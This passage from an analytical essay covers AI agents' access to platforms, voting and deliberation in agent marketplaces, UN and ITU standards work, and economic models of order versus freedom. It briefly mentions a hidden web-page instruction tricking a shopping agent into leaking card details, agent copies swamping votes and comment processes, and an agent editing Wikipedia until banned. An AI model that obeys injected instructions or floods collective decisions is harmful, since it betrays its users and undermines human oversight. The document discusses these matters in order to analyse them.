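Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. At that rate, a site's traffic would nearly double if 5% of its users switched to agents (0.95 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95). The proposal lets platforms restrict agents when they can show such costs. It also lets them block programs that collect training data, which still cause most of the load. On sites that use Cloudflare, a web security company, those programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users. These allowances are a good reply to demands for a total ban. A fee could cover the cost of agent traffic, or a cap on each user's traffic could limit it, while leaving agents free to enter.

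Sometimes the burden falls on people. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist edited Wikipedia pages and wrote new ones until the site banned it. The volunteers who review changes can manage one such agent, but hundreds could overwhelm them. Pattison and colleagues accept the ban. A fee would be a poor substitute, because the money wouldn't give volunteers more time.

Pattison and colleagues give a less complete answer on security. Identification helps a shop tell a customer's agent from a thief's, but the customer's agent is still unsafe if a hidden instruction on a web page could trick it into giving away card details. Their principles allow a platform to act on test results, so it could refuse any agent that failed a published security test. But a platform that sells its own agent would have a reason to write a test that rivals fail, so someone independent would need to review the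 test. They suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could act against platforms that block agents secretly. This would expose some unfair blocking, but the agency would still need technical help to judge whether a security test was sound.

The reply about advertising is the weakest. Pattison and colleagues compare agents to ad blockers, which are legal, and expect licensing deals and small payments by agents to replace some of the lost income. But the right to use an ad blocker doesn't oblige a site to serve people who use one, and some sites refuse.

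How much a site loses when agents visit also depends on how it makes money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shop makes $4 on an order and $3 from advertisements the customer sees while shopping. If an agent places the order, the shop loses the $3 but still makes the $4. A recipe site whose only income is a cent of advertising per visit earns nothing from an agent and pays to serve it. Pattison and colleagues say that protecting an advertising model doesn't justify banning agents, but they also permit restrictions based on cost. Those positions are consistent if the recipe site may charge agents but not exclude them. Amazon has a weaker claim to compensation than the recipe site because it still gets the sale.

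Finally, platforms own their sites, and American law generally doesn't make businesses help their competitors. The Supreme Court confirmed this in a 2004 case about Verizon's telephone network. Pattison and colleagues accept that precedent is against them and argue for new legislation. They note that the law has long protected screen readers, which read pages aloud for blind users, so owning a site doesn't give a platform complete control over how people use it. They also argue that platforms which present themselves as neutral meeting places shouldn't dictate how people access them. This argument applies better to a marketplace full of outside sellers than to a shop selling its own stock.

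The argument that owners may exclude agents from their property is much stronger for a small bookshop than for a dominant marketplace. If the bookshop bans agents, its customers can easily go elsewhere, and its owner's wishes seem reason enough. But an agent that can't enter the site where most people shop loses much of its value, and the site's owner may gain a captive market for its own agent.

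### Chosen agents or an open web

Rothschild and colleagues (2026) contrast a future of closed platforms that admit chosen agents with an open web of agents. The market in late 2026 looks more like the closed version. Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse* reports that Amazon is promoting its own assistant, which more than 400 million customers have used over the past year. Meta has signed up Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify as partners for Muse, which more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up by late October.

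A closed platform can keep order more easily because its owner knows every agent it admits and can expel any that cheat. But the owner decides whose interests that order serves. Amazon says that American customers who use its assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. This may be because the assistant helps them find things they want, because it steers them towards more expensive products, or because people placing large orders are more likely to use it. An outside agent that compared Amazon's offers with Walmart's would give customers a way to check the assistant's recommendations.

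Closed platforms are much worse for freedom of entry, especially for developers. If each developer needs permission from each shop, 50 developers and 200 shops need 10,000 agreements. With a common standard, each of the 250 would adopt it once. Meta is large enough to get Walmart's attention, but a start-up may not get a reply. Amazon defends its position by comparing agents to food delivery apps, which it says normally need a restaurant's consent. If agents need consent too, a new agent can't use any shop until one agrees, whereas under the delegation principle it could immediately use every shop that lacked a good reason to refuse it.

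Authorisation establishes whom an agent acts for, but Chaffer explains that even a properly authorised agent can't compare prices or place an order if shops keep it out. He calls the result "agentic inequality", meaning that some agents can do less than others because they have less access, even when their users have given them the same authority.

Suppose a laptop costs $450 at one shop, $430 at a second and $400 at a third. A student's home-made agent can enter only the first shop, while a large company's agent can enter the first two thanks to a partnership. The student pays $450 and the company's user pays $430, even if the agents are equally good at finding bargains. Someone with time to visit all three shops in person can pay $400. Open access would remove this difference, but people who can afford better agents may still get better deals. Pattison and colleagues cite early evidence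 that weaker agents predictably lose out when they negotiate with stronger ones.

An open web would also make order harder to keep, because an agent that one shop bans for fraud could move to another unless shops shared records. Chaffer wants common protocols to carry an agent's identity and history between sites. If shops came to rely on a single registry for these records, whoever controlled it could shut an agent out of all of them, which is more power than Amazon has over Muse.

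## Democratic participation: who has a say in the rules

One way to limit the power of whoever runs a shared registry is to give the people who depend on it a say in its rules. Freedom to join a system doesn't by itself give people any influence over how it works.

### Joining and governing

A society can be open in who may join and in who makes the rules. Almost anyone can sell on eBay, but the company writes the terms. In the Swiss village of Törbel, where farmers shared an alpine meadow, citizens voted on the rules, which from 1483 denied grazing rights to outsiders who bought land there. Wikipedia is open in both ways, since almost anyone can edit it and the editors settle most of its policies by discussion. A shopping platform is open in neither way if its owner admits only a few chosen agents and sets the terms.

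A closed group that governs itself can treat newcomers worse than an owner would. The sellers already on the laptop site might vote to keep rivals out, while the company that owns the site would earn more by letting them in, at least if it charges a fee on each sale.

People without a vote can sometimes protect themselves by leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and called attempts to change an organisation from within "voice". The threat of exit restrains the laptop site's owner only if sellers have somewhere else to go. A seller who would lose five years of good reviews by moving needs a vote more than one who joined last week.

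### Whose vote, and how many

Principals have an obvious claim to a say, because the rules bind their agents and principals lose the deposits. But the rules also affect people who never use the site. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar think capable agents are likely to displace many workers, and they warn that growing inequality can turn voters towards leaders who attack democratic institutions. A clerk who loses her job to an agent has a large stake in the rules for agents.

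It is hard to give a vote to everyone affected by a decision because, as the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007, who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Nobody knows that before the vote, so to avoid leaving anyone out, the organisers would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could be nearly everybody.

A more practical approach gives votes to the people who are subject to the rules and a right to be heard to others with a serious stake. On the laptop site, buyers and sellers would vote on the deposit, while repair shops could give evidence and object. This does little for the clerk, who can get more help from a national legislature than from a marketplace.

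AI agents have a weak claim to a vote. If an agent votes the way its user wants, she gets a second vote, and if it votes differently, it acts against her wishes. The case for listening to agents would be stronger if they had interests of their own, but it would still be unclear how to count copies of the same agent.

If each agent gets one vote, someone can control the outcome by running many copies of an agent, even without cheating. Suppose 900 buyers and 99 sellers run one agent each, and another seller runs 1,000, all openly registered in its name. That seller has 1,000 of the 1,999 votes and wins every majority vote. Registration shows who runs the copies, but it doesn't stop the copies from voting.

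If each person gets one vote, a seller has one vote however many agents they run. The site then has to check that each voter is a different human being. Most agent registers would not establish this, because the party responsible for an agent may be a company. Giving each company a vote would encourage people to set up more companies to gain votes.

Buyers would also outnumber sellers by nine to one, so they could vote for a $5,000 deposit and might discover only later that most sellers had left. The site could require a majority within each group, but any fifty sellers could then block a change that every buyer wanted.

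Even with one vote per person, copies of an AI agent can dominate the discussion before the vote. In 2017, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A site could list each argument once, with the number of verified people behind it, so that a thousand copies repeating a point would add nothing.

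### Control over who decides what is wrong

A vote on the deposit matters less if the company alone decides which listings are dishonest. Hadfield's account of democracy is about who controls such decisions. It builds on the model in which buyers boycott sellers whom a shared body has found at fault. She considers an order democratic if that body reflects the members' equal worth, listens to them and is ultimately under their control. The core of democracy, in her view, is the members' collective ability to reshape the body or build a new one.

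Hadfield draws on the political scientist David Stasavage, who found early forms of democracy in indigenous North America, ancient Mesopotamia and precolonial Central Africa. Rulers there often could not force people to obey, so they had to seek consent. Anyone who disliked a decision could refuse to cooperate or leave.

Buyers have similar power in a market where boycotts are the only penalty. The laptop site's deposit makes order easier to keep, but it removes this informal veto. Agents that carried out every penalty the site announced would remove it too. A formal vote would give buyers some of that power back.

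Hadfield is sceptical of attempts to collect people's values and build them into AI systems, because a democratic society keeps changing its norms. She wants agents to have "normative competence", which means noticing when others penalise an action, working out what they object to, and adjusting. This ability would probably help agents fit into a changing society. But an agent that adapts to whatever others punish would fit equally well into a guild or Sparta, so whether the order is democratic still depends on who controls the body that defines wrongs.

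Törnberg adds a protection that people can have even without a vote. Under his principle of contestable authority, explicit rules determine who holds power, the holders must account for how they use it, and others can challenge their decisions. In his example, a research journal for AI agents, editors would earn their authority through the quality of their past decisions. They would record their reasons, and an independent appeal could overturn their decisions.

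Törnberg also warns that scoring editors on performance may reward conformity, and that promoting those who score well may concentrate power in an established group. Appeals can repeat the original bias unless they are independent, especially if both judges run on the same language model. A seller who loses $320 should be able to appeal to a person, or at least to a different model.

An appeal helps when somebody has misapplied a rule, but it is less useful when the rule itself is bad. An honest appeal panel might confirm that a student must pay a $1,000 deposit because the rules require it.

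### How many people should have to agree?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyze how to choose a voting rule by imagining a person who must pick one before she knows which votes she will lose. If few people have to agree, she risks others imposing harmful decisions on her. This risk falls as the required share of votes rises, and disappears at unanimity because she can veto any decision.

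But the more people have to agree, the more time and bargaining each decision takes. This cost rises steeply near unanimity, when each holdout can demand a concession. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

With invented numbers, let k be the share of voters who must agree. The cost of being outvoted is 100(1 − k)², and the cost of deciding is 50k². The total is

100(1 − k)² + 50k².

Its slope, −200(1 − k) + 100k, is zero at k = 2/3, so a two-thirds majority is best. The total cost is 33.3 there, compared with 37.5 for a simple majority, which has no special status in the model, and 50 for unanimity.

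If deciding takes half as much effort, at 25k², the slope is −200(1 − k) + 50k and the best share rises to 80%. Easier deliberation is therefore a reason to seek wider agreement. The total falls to 20, but it would have fallen to 22.2 even if the site had kept its two-thirds rule, so most of the benefit comes from easier decisions rather than the stricter rule.

The model leaves out the harm done by rules that people fail to change. Under an 80% rule, just over a fifth of the voters can lock in a bad deposit for ever. The political scientist Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that a simple majority gives a person the best chance of getting the result she votes for, if each voter is independently as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it. A higher threshold makes more sense for decisions that are hard to reverse than for adjusting a deposit that is already causing harm.

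The model also counts only the people who vote. No voting threshold, not even unanimity among existing sellers, can protect the newcomers they keep out.

### Letting agents deliberate for people

AI agents could plausibly make decisions quicker and easier. They can read a forty-page proposal, find out what thousands of other agents would accept and draft a compromise within the hour. It's less clear that they would make it easier to bargain with holdouts. A person who blocks a deal eventually gets tired, but an agent told to win the best terms can keep refusing with almost no effort. Agents might therefore make a two-thirds majority easier to reach and unanimity harder.

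Lazar and Cuéllar argue that democracy needs both participation and delegation. Delegation lets governments use expertise and keep up with fast, complicated changes, though people can reasonably differ on how much to delegate. But participation has value apart from the decisions it produces. People who take part show commitment by giving their time, learn from the experience, work out together which goals to value, and avoid intermediaries who may dilute their preferences.

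An agent that votes based on its principal's past purchases would miss much of this. A buyer who has always chosen the cheapest laptop might support a higher deposit after hearing from someone whose battery died in a week. Her agent can predict what she wanted before that conversation, but her view may have changed since.

A bias that all the agents share can swing a vote, just as it can distort prices. In another invented vote, 495 of the 900 buyers prefer a $100 deposit and 405 prefer $320. If each agent has a one-in-ten chance of misreading its principal, errors in the two directions partly cancel, and the lower deposit still wins with about 486 votes. If instead all the agents lean towards caution, so that they misread one in ten of the buyers who want the lower deposit and nobody else, the lower deposit gets about 446 votes and loses. The shared bias changes the result even though it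 causes only about 50 mistakes, compared with about 90 in the first case.

A reasonable compromise is to have agents summarise proposals and look for acceptable terms, while people cast the votes. The site could also pay fifty randomly chosen users to study a proposal and publish their advice. This would take more of people's time than leaving everything to agents, but less than asking a thousand people to read forty pages.

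### Slow votes and fast markets

Public deliberation may seem too slow for a market where agents trade thousands of times a second. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, acknowledge that periodic human checks can't keep up with agents. But they object to the usual answer, more automated systems for identity, registration and licensing, because each new system leaves less room for people to make decisions.

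They want people to define and record agents' goals, so that responsibility can be traced to a person, and to lead the auditing. They would spread authority among many centres, with local experiments under human supervision. Their example is an Australian government platform where public servants test AI tools. This is quite different from letting the public govern a market, so it's weak evidence that the public could. Their criticism also applies better to automatic enforcement than to registration, because a register that names a responsible person gives people somebody to question.

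The objection about speed is much weaker once we separate making a rule from applying it. Törnberg distinguishes three kinds of rules, following Ostrom's later work. Constitutional rules settle who has authority, collective-choice rules govern how people make policy, and operational rules cover everyday conduct. Agents may need operational rules applied in milliseconds, but people usually have time to discuss the other two kinds.

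Stock exchanges already use emergency rules set in advance. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, except near the end of the day. Regulators approved the threshold after inviting public comments, so the exchanges could apply it on four days in March 2020 without holding a debate while prices were falling.

Human-led audits can also work in fast markets. If 6% of laptop sales are dishonest, a random sample of 100 has only about a 0.2% chance (0.94¹⁰⁰) of containing no dishonest sale. An auditor can check those 100 sales over a week, however quickly the agents made them. Audits are too slow to stop a ten-second crash, so people need to agree in advance on an automatic halt.

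Making a rule and applying it are hard to separate when applying it takes a lot of judgement. A program that decides a thousand times whether 72% battery capacity counts as "light wear" has in effect made a rule that nobody voted on. The site could publish the pattern in these decisions and let users overrule it. The site may also need to act before a vote when agents find a new way to cheat. An emergency rule could expire after thirty days unless users approved it, so that the company couldn't use a series of emergencies to take over rule-making.

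### Testing political institutions on agents

Researchers have begun to organise AI agents like historical governments. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026), cited by Marsden and colleagues, compares seven ways of dividing up a task, each based on a political system, with a single agent working alone.

In the version based on China's Qin and Han dynasties, work passes down a chain of command. The Tang version has a reviewer who can send a plan back for revision, and the version based on Japan's Edo period lets several units work in parallel. In the Athenian version, one agent makes a proposal and seven others vote on it by majority. Each arrangement ran on three language models and two sets of tasks. These are the average scores, in percent, on 23 shorter tasks such as drafting emails and managing calendars:

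| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| US federal | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athenian | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

The best arrangement differed by model. The Tang reviewer helped MiniMax reach its highest score, but it rejected Kimi's plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of Kimi's 23 tasks ran out of steps. On 104 longer tasks, the gap between the best and worst arrangements shrank from around 60 percentage points to 8–12.

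Across the six combinations of model and task set, the Qin-Han chain of command beat the single agent every time, while the Athenian arrangement beat it only twice and never came first. These results may not be enough to conclude that hierarchy suits agents better than democracy.

The experiment can't support that conclusion. Fei and colleagues ran each combination once, so chance may explain some of the differences. The arrangements also differed in their number of agents and in the instructions describing each agent's role, so it is hard to attribute the results to structure alone. More importantly, the seven Athenian voters ran on the same model and voted on how to do somebody else's task. They couldn't change the rules, and the score measured only how well they did the task. By Hadfield's standard this is a committee, and the results are useful mainly to a firm organising its own agents.

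*Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing the rules of exchange in a market changed the overall outcome, even when the agents were built on the same models and had the same payoffs. But it compared ways of trading, so it doesn't help to choose between setting rules by a vote and letting an owner decide them.

Good procedures can matter no matter who makes the rules. In Marsden and colleagues' simulated mining settlement, a tribunal decided whether sabotage had caused a mine face to collapse. The researchers changed one rule so that each warning sign kept a record of the reading it had replaced, and a sudden change triggered a closer inspection. False accusations fell from 44 to 4 in 107 sabotage cases, with the same inhabitants, which were simple programs in this test. Sellers who fear wrongful penalties might gain more from such a fix than from a vote on the deposit, though a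 vote could help them get it.

Experiments with people give a further reason to let participants choose their rules. In one, reported in *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010), groups voted on whether to fine players who exploited a cooperative partner. The software sometimes imposed or withheld the fine at random, regardless of the vote, so the researchers could compare groups that had chosen the fine with groups that had it forced on them. The fine's effect on cooperation was 40% larger when the group had chosen it.

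None of the agent experiments above tested for a similar effect. An agent may follow a rule equally well no matter who made it. In that case, any gain in cooperation would have to come from principals, for example if sellers who had voted for a rule gave their agents more honest instructions.

### Who can speak, and who can vote

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is one of the bodies writing technical standards for AI agents. Its security group, Study Group 17, went from eight work items on agents to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update. Companies and universities that pay to join can submit proposals and speak. Only governments can vote, though the group mostly works by consensus. To have a say, a laptop seller would have to influence her government or work for a member organisation.

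A separate ITU focus group on trust and identity for people and agents began in July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments. Non-members can contribute to ITU focus groups, but they don't gain a vote on standards by doing so, because focus groups can't approve standards. This one passes its work on to Study Group 17.

Developing countries were well represented at the June meeting of the ITU's Study Group 17. Of the 42 governments that sent delegations, 29 were World Bank clients, 17 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The bank's clients also include large economies such as India and Brazil. The 42 governments were only about a fifth of the ITU's member states, and attendance figures don't show who wrote the proposals.

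On 15 December 2026, the UN General Assembly is to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI. Biometric Update expects it to discuss who sets the rules for identifying autonomous AI systems, securing them and holding them to account. The meeting is meant to build support for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for 3 and 4 May 2027 (The Korea Times, *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue*, 2026). Informal meetings of the Assembly don't adopt resolutions, so this one can influence later negotiations but won't settle the rules.

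The Global Dialogue gives many people a chance to speak. Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reports that the first one, in July 2026, brought together more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries and drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments are also paying more attention to AI. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations mentioned it in their speeches at the Assembly's general debate in September, up from five delegations four years earlier.

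UN member states disagree about whether the UN is the right place for these decisions. The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. A rule that the United States rejects would be hard to apply to the leading developers based there.

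In November, a UN committee approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, while *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports 42. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI. The full General Assembly is to consider the draft in December, but neither report connects this to the meeting on the 15th.

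Governments cast all these votes, and some groups want the public to have a more direct say. Biometric Update reports that 58 legislators from 36 countries have signed a declaration calling for negotiations on a UN convention. Their network wants parliamentarians to have a formal role in shaping it. Felipe Paullier, the UN's senior official for youth, said young people were "among the least present where its rules are written", as quoted in WAM's *UAE Mission in New York launches ‘Youth 360’* (2026).

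The campaign group Democracy Without Borders proposes global citizens' assemblies, whose members are usually chosen by lot. If 193 people were drawn at random from the world's population, about 34 would come from India, which has one of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly.

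## How economists model the trade-off between order and freedom

Voting is one way to restrain whoever controls the rules. Economists have also asked how much power anyone should have, since whoever can stop sellers from cheating can also cheat the sellers. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) offers a simple way to compare the danger of cheating by sellers with the danger of abuse by those who police them.

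### Two kinds of loss

Economists who model this trade-off call the two dangers disorder and dictatorship. Disorder is harm that private parties do to one another, such as theft, broken agreements and monopoly prices. Dictatorship is harm by the state and its officials, who may seize property or help established firms keep rivals out. Corruption can add to either. A seller who bribes an inspector to escape a deserved fine adds to disorder, while an inspector who invents a rule and charges sellers to get around it adds to dictatorship.

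A society can control private harm in four main ways, each of which gives officials more power than the last. Under private ordering, laptop buyers would rely on sellers' reputations and boycotts. With courts, a buyer could sue over a worn battery. Under regulation, an agency would write rules for listings, inspect them and fine sellers. Under state control, the government would sell the laptops itself.

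A society can also combine the four. For example, a legislature could require every listing to state the battery's measured capacity, and leave buyers to sue sellers who don't comply. A buyer can prove more easily that a number is missing than that "light wear" was a lie. Djankov and colleagues add that a precise rule leaves judges less discretion, which makes them harder to bribe or persuade.

Every arrangement leaves some of both losses, since nobody enforces any rule perfectly. The institutional possibility frontier is the set of arrangements under which a society can't reduce disorder any further without adding to dictatorship. Djankov and colleagues measure both losses in the same units and look for the lowest total. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

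| Arrangement | Disorder | Dictatorship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private ordering | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Courts | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Regulation | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| State control | 1 | 9 | 10 |

Regulation is best, with a total loss of 7. Each step towards more control prevents less disorder and adds more dictatorship than the one before. Moving from private ordering to courts prevents 4 units of disorder and adds 1 unit of dictatorship, while moving from regulation to state control prevents only 2 units of disorder and adds 5 of dictatorship. Someone who cared only about minimizing disorder would choose state control.

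In this model, freedom means only that people suffer little harm from those in control. Having a vote does not count in itself, so a harmless monarch would score as well as a harmless democracy. Freedom of entry counts only to the extent that keeping people out causes a loss.

### What changes the best arrangement

Suppose buyers get a better way to trace an agent to its owner, and this cuts disorder under courts from 6 to 3. The total for courts falls to 5, so courts become the best arrangement. Regulation now has the same disorder as courts and twice the dictatorship, so it's no longer on the frontier. A measure that increases order can therefore make a freer arrangement the best one.

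This works only if tracing helps courts more than it helps regulators. It may well, because a buyer can't sue an unknown seller, while an agency can take down a false listing without knowing who posted it. But if tracing also cut disorder under regulation from 3 to 1, both arrangements would total 5. Tracing can also help officials harass people. If it raised dictatorship under courts from 2 to 4, courts would total 7, the same as regulation without tracing.

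Agents may also increase disorder. Djankov and colleagues argue that private parties get more chances to take from one another when production grows and people interact faster. Whether fast agent markets need stricter control depends on how much harm the extra control would prevent. If agents add 5 to disorder under every arrangement, each total rises by 5 and regulation remains best. If they triple disorder everywhere, the totals become 31, 20, 13 and 12, and state control becomes best.

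The best arrangement also depends on how far people can trust those in control. If officials do twice as much harm as in the table, the totals are 12, 10, 11 and 19, so courts are best. For this reason, Djankov and colleagues think developing countries often need less regulation than rich ones, even though they suffer more disorder. Many have too much regulation because colonial powers brought in legal systems that suited their own conditions. A new agent marketplace with plenty of fraud and nobody checking on its owner may be in a similar position, so copying the rulebook of a closely supervised stock exchange could do more harm than good.

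These totals count a dollar lost to a cheat and a dollar lost to an official as equally bad. Dallago (2003), in *Comparative Economic Systems and the New Comparative Economics*, suggests that a society could weight them differently if it dislikes one more. With the numbers in the table, state control is best if disorder counts for more than 2.5 times as much as dictatorship. Courts are best if dictatorship counts for between 1.5 and 4 times as much as disorder, and private ordering is best above that. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about the best arrangement.

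### What a ruler takes

Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) partly explains why anyone in power would choose the lowest total. It assumes that rulers are selfish. "Roving bandits" who loot a place and move on leave people little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" who controls a territory can do better by taking a regular share as tax. He also gains from keeping the peace and providing public goods, because a richer territory yields more tax. Olson calls this stake in everybody's output an "encompassing interest".

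The bandit's restraint depends on whether he expects to stay in power. A ruler who expects to fall soon does better to seize any asset worth more than the tax it would yield before then. Olson thinks this is one reason autocracies rarely have good economies for long, since nobody can be sure who will succeed the ruler.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, compare this ruler with a majority whose members also earn money in the market. A simplified version shows why the majority takes less. Suppose that at tax rate t, people earn a total of 100(1 − t), because higher taxes discourage work. A ruler who lives on tax alone receives

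100t(1 − t).

The slope, 100 − 200t, is zero at t = 50%. People then earn 50, of which the ruler takes half.

Now suppose the rulers also earn 40% of all after-tax income, which is 100(1 − t)². They receive

100t(1 − t) + 40(1 − t)².

The slope is now 20 − 120t, which is zero at t = 1/6, a tax rate of about 17%. Total income rises to about 83, and the people outside the ruling group keep about 42, compared with the 25 that all the first ruler's subjects kept together. The second group taxes less because it loses some of its own earnings when taxes discourage work, not because it is kinder.

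If the ruling group earns half or more of after-tax income, its best tax rate in this example is zero. McGuire and Olson call a majority with a large enough share "super-encompassing" and prove that it redistributes no income to itself. It may still tax to fund public goods, which this example leaves out.

This is a reason to support democratic participation even if voters aren't fair. But the argument depends on the majority's share of income. A majority that together earned only 5% of after-tax income would set a tax of about 47%, nearly as high as the lone ruler's.

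### A platform as ruler

A company that charges agents for access to a marketplace is in a similar position, though neither paper is about platforms. Suppose the company takes a share t of what sellers' agents earn, and they earn 100(1 − t) in total before the fee. If fees are its only income, the company sets a fee of 50%. A cooperative of sellers who earn 40% of what is left after the fee would set about 17%. Either owner has a selfish reason to control fraud, because more trade brings in more fees.

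The comparison is misleading, though, when the company also sells its own laptops there. The majority that earns money in the market loses income when a tax shrinks the economy, but the company may gain customers when a fee drives out rival sellers. Suppose it picks up half the sales its rivals lose and makes a 20% profit on them. It then receives 100t(1 − t) + 10t, which is highest at a fee of 55%, compared with 50% if it sold no laptops of its own.

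Sellers can also leave a platform more easily than most people can leave a country. If they respond to fees so strongly that their earnings on the site are 100(1 − 2t) at a fee rate of t, the best fee for an owner whose only income is fees falls to 25%.

Unlike Olson's bandit, a platform owner usually has to answer to courts. This matters for the laptop site, which holds a $320 deposit from each of its sixty sellers, or $19,200 in total. If the site earns $1,000 a month in fees and expects to close in a year, it will collect only $12,000 more. An owner with no fear of the law would make more by keeping the deposits and disappearing. The deposits keep sellers honest, but they would be safer with an independent third party.

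An elected users' council might not restrain an owner who keeps charging high fees. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, study an autocratic and a democratic government that compete peacefully to govern the same place. They show that the democratic government will shut itself down for the good of its own voters. Local councils under an autocrat would also stay inactive, even if free to tax and spend.

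This may be because the autocrat takes a share of any gains the democratic government produces. Suppose a users' council could spend $10,000 of members' money on fraud checks that would raise sellers' earnings by $16,000. If the company takes half the increase, members gain only $8,000, less than the checks cost, and would sensibly vote against them. The council might have more effect if it could vote on the company's fee.

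### Can anyone measure the losses?

Real numbers for these models would be hard to find. Hadfield and Koh noted in 2025 that researchers had few benchmarks for systems with many agents. Some disorder is fairly easy to estimate, though. If buyers on the laptop site prove 12 lies in 1,000 sales, and normally prove one lie in five, about 60 of those sales were dishonest. If each dishonest sale cost the buyer $60, buyers lost about $3,600 in total. The one-in-five figure is hard to know, but random audits could help estimate it.

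Those in control do much of their harm by preventing useful things from happening, such as a sale by someone who couldn't afford to join a site. Suppose a site for selling laptops has about 1,000 sales a year whether it charges sellers a deposit of $100 or $320. The higher deposit cuts dishonest sales from 60 to 20 and saves buyers $2,400. If it also drives away forty sellers who can't afford it, and each would have earned $100, they lose $4,000, so the lower deposit is better. But to make this comparison, the company would have to know what those sellers would have earned, and some may have lost less because they sold their laptops elsewhere.

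It's also unclear which column those sellers belong in. Djankov and colleagues define dictatorship as expropriation, and a company that sets a deposit in good faith hasn't taken anything from a student who can't afford it. But leaving her out would make strict rules look less harmful than they are. The definition also concerns the state, so monopoly prices charged by a private marketplace would count as disorder. For agent societies, the second column is more useful if it covers all the harm that control does, whoever is in control and whatever their intentions.

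Simulated markets could provide rough estimates, since researchers can run the same agents under several arrangements. The collusion experiment described earlier estimated the losses from disorder this way, but its enforcer was a program with no interests of its own. Researchers could estimate the losses from an enforcer abusing its power by giving the job to an agent that keeps some of the fines.

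### Must order and freedom conflict?

Order and freedom conflict on the frontier by definition, because a society there can't reduce one loss without increasing the other. But many arrangements aren't on the frontier. Djankov and colleagues give the example of price controls, which let officials favour particular firms and also cause queues and bribery, so abolishing them can reduce both losses. Defining "light wear" on the laptop site could do the same.

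Both losses can also fall if the frontier moves. Djankov and colleagues use the term "civic capital" for a society's ability to get its members to cooperate, and this ability determines how low its losses can go. They trace it to culture, education, technology and a history of working together, among other things. In their view, Sweden could try either very free markets or socialism and still do reasonably well, while property in Albania would be insecure even under the best arrangement available.

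*The New Comparative Political Economy* (Boettke, Coyne and colleagues, 2005) largely supports this approach and gives private arbitration as an example of an improvement. Traders who take a dispute to a body such as the American Arbitration Association can deter cheating without giving officials another power to abuse. AI agents could likewise agree on an arbitrator before each sale.

Arbitration still depends on the state, though, because the winner may have to go to court if the loser refuses to pay. An arbitrator that most shops required would raise the same worry as a single shared registry, unless agents could choose among several.

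Order and freedom therefore need not conflict until a society has used up improvements of this kind. Nobody has measured how close agent markets are to that point. Their rules are new and often vague, so there is probably still room to reduce both losses, though any particular proposal might not do so.

### When disorder elsewhere pays

Olson's ruler wants his own territory to prosper, but he may gain when other places are in chaos. Suppose a seller can earn $100 a month on an orderly platform before paying its fee. If fraud is so common elsewhere that she could earn only $20 there, the platform can charge her up to $80. If better tracing made the rest of the web safe enough for her to earn $60 there, the platform could charge her at most $40. The platform therefore has a reason to oppose better tracing, even if it would also reduce fraud on the platform a little.

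Some powerful people can profit from disorder at home. Djankov and colleagues cite research on Russia under Boris Yeltsin arguing that oligarchs with influence over the government preferred weak institutions because they could extract more under them.

*Institutional Specialization* uses a model of self-interested rulers to show how trade can make countries diverge. Some rulers share power and build the rule of law, which lets their countries produce goods that depend on good institutions. Others keep power within a small group and rely on raw materials. Opening up to trade can leave some people worse off, even though it improves institutions elsewhere. Something similar could happen among platforms for AI agents if a few safe ones served careful traders while others profited from fraud.

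Economists can still use the frontier to add up losses if it covers the whole economy, including the sites that the controller of an orderly platform would like to keep dangerous. But they can't expect controllers who each look after their own territory to minimize the total loss for everyone.

### Who moves a society along the frontier?

Dallago doubts that two kinds of loss can capture everything important about an economy. He imagines two countries with similar laws, one with mostly small firms and the other with mostly large ones. Two agent markets could also have the same rules, while one uses many models and the other runs entirely on one flawed model. Djankov and colleagues could answer that such differences change the position or slope of the frontier. That's a fair reply, but the frontier explains less by itself with each difference they account for this way.

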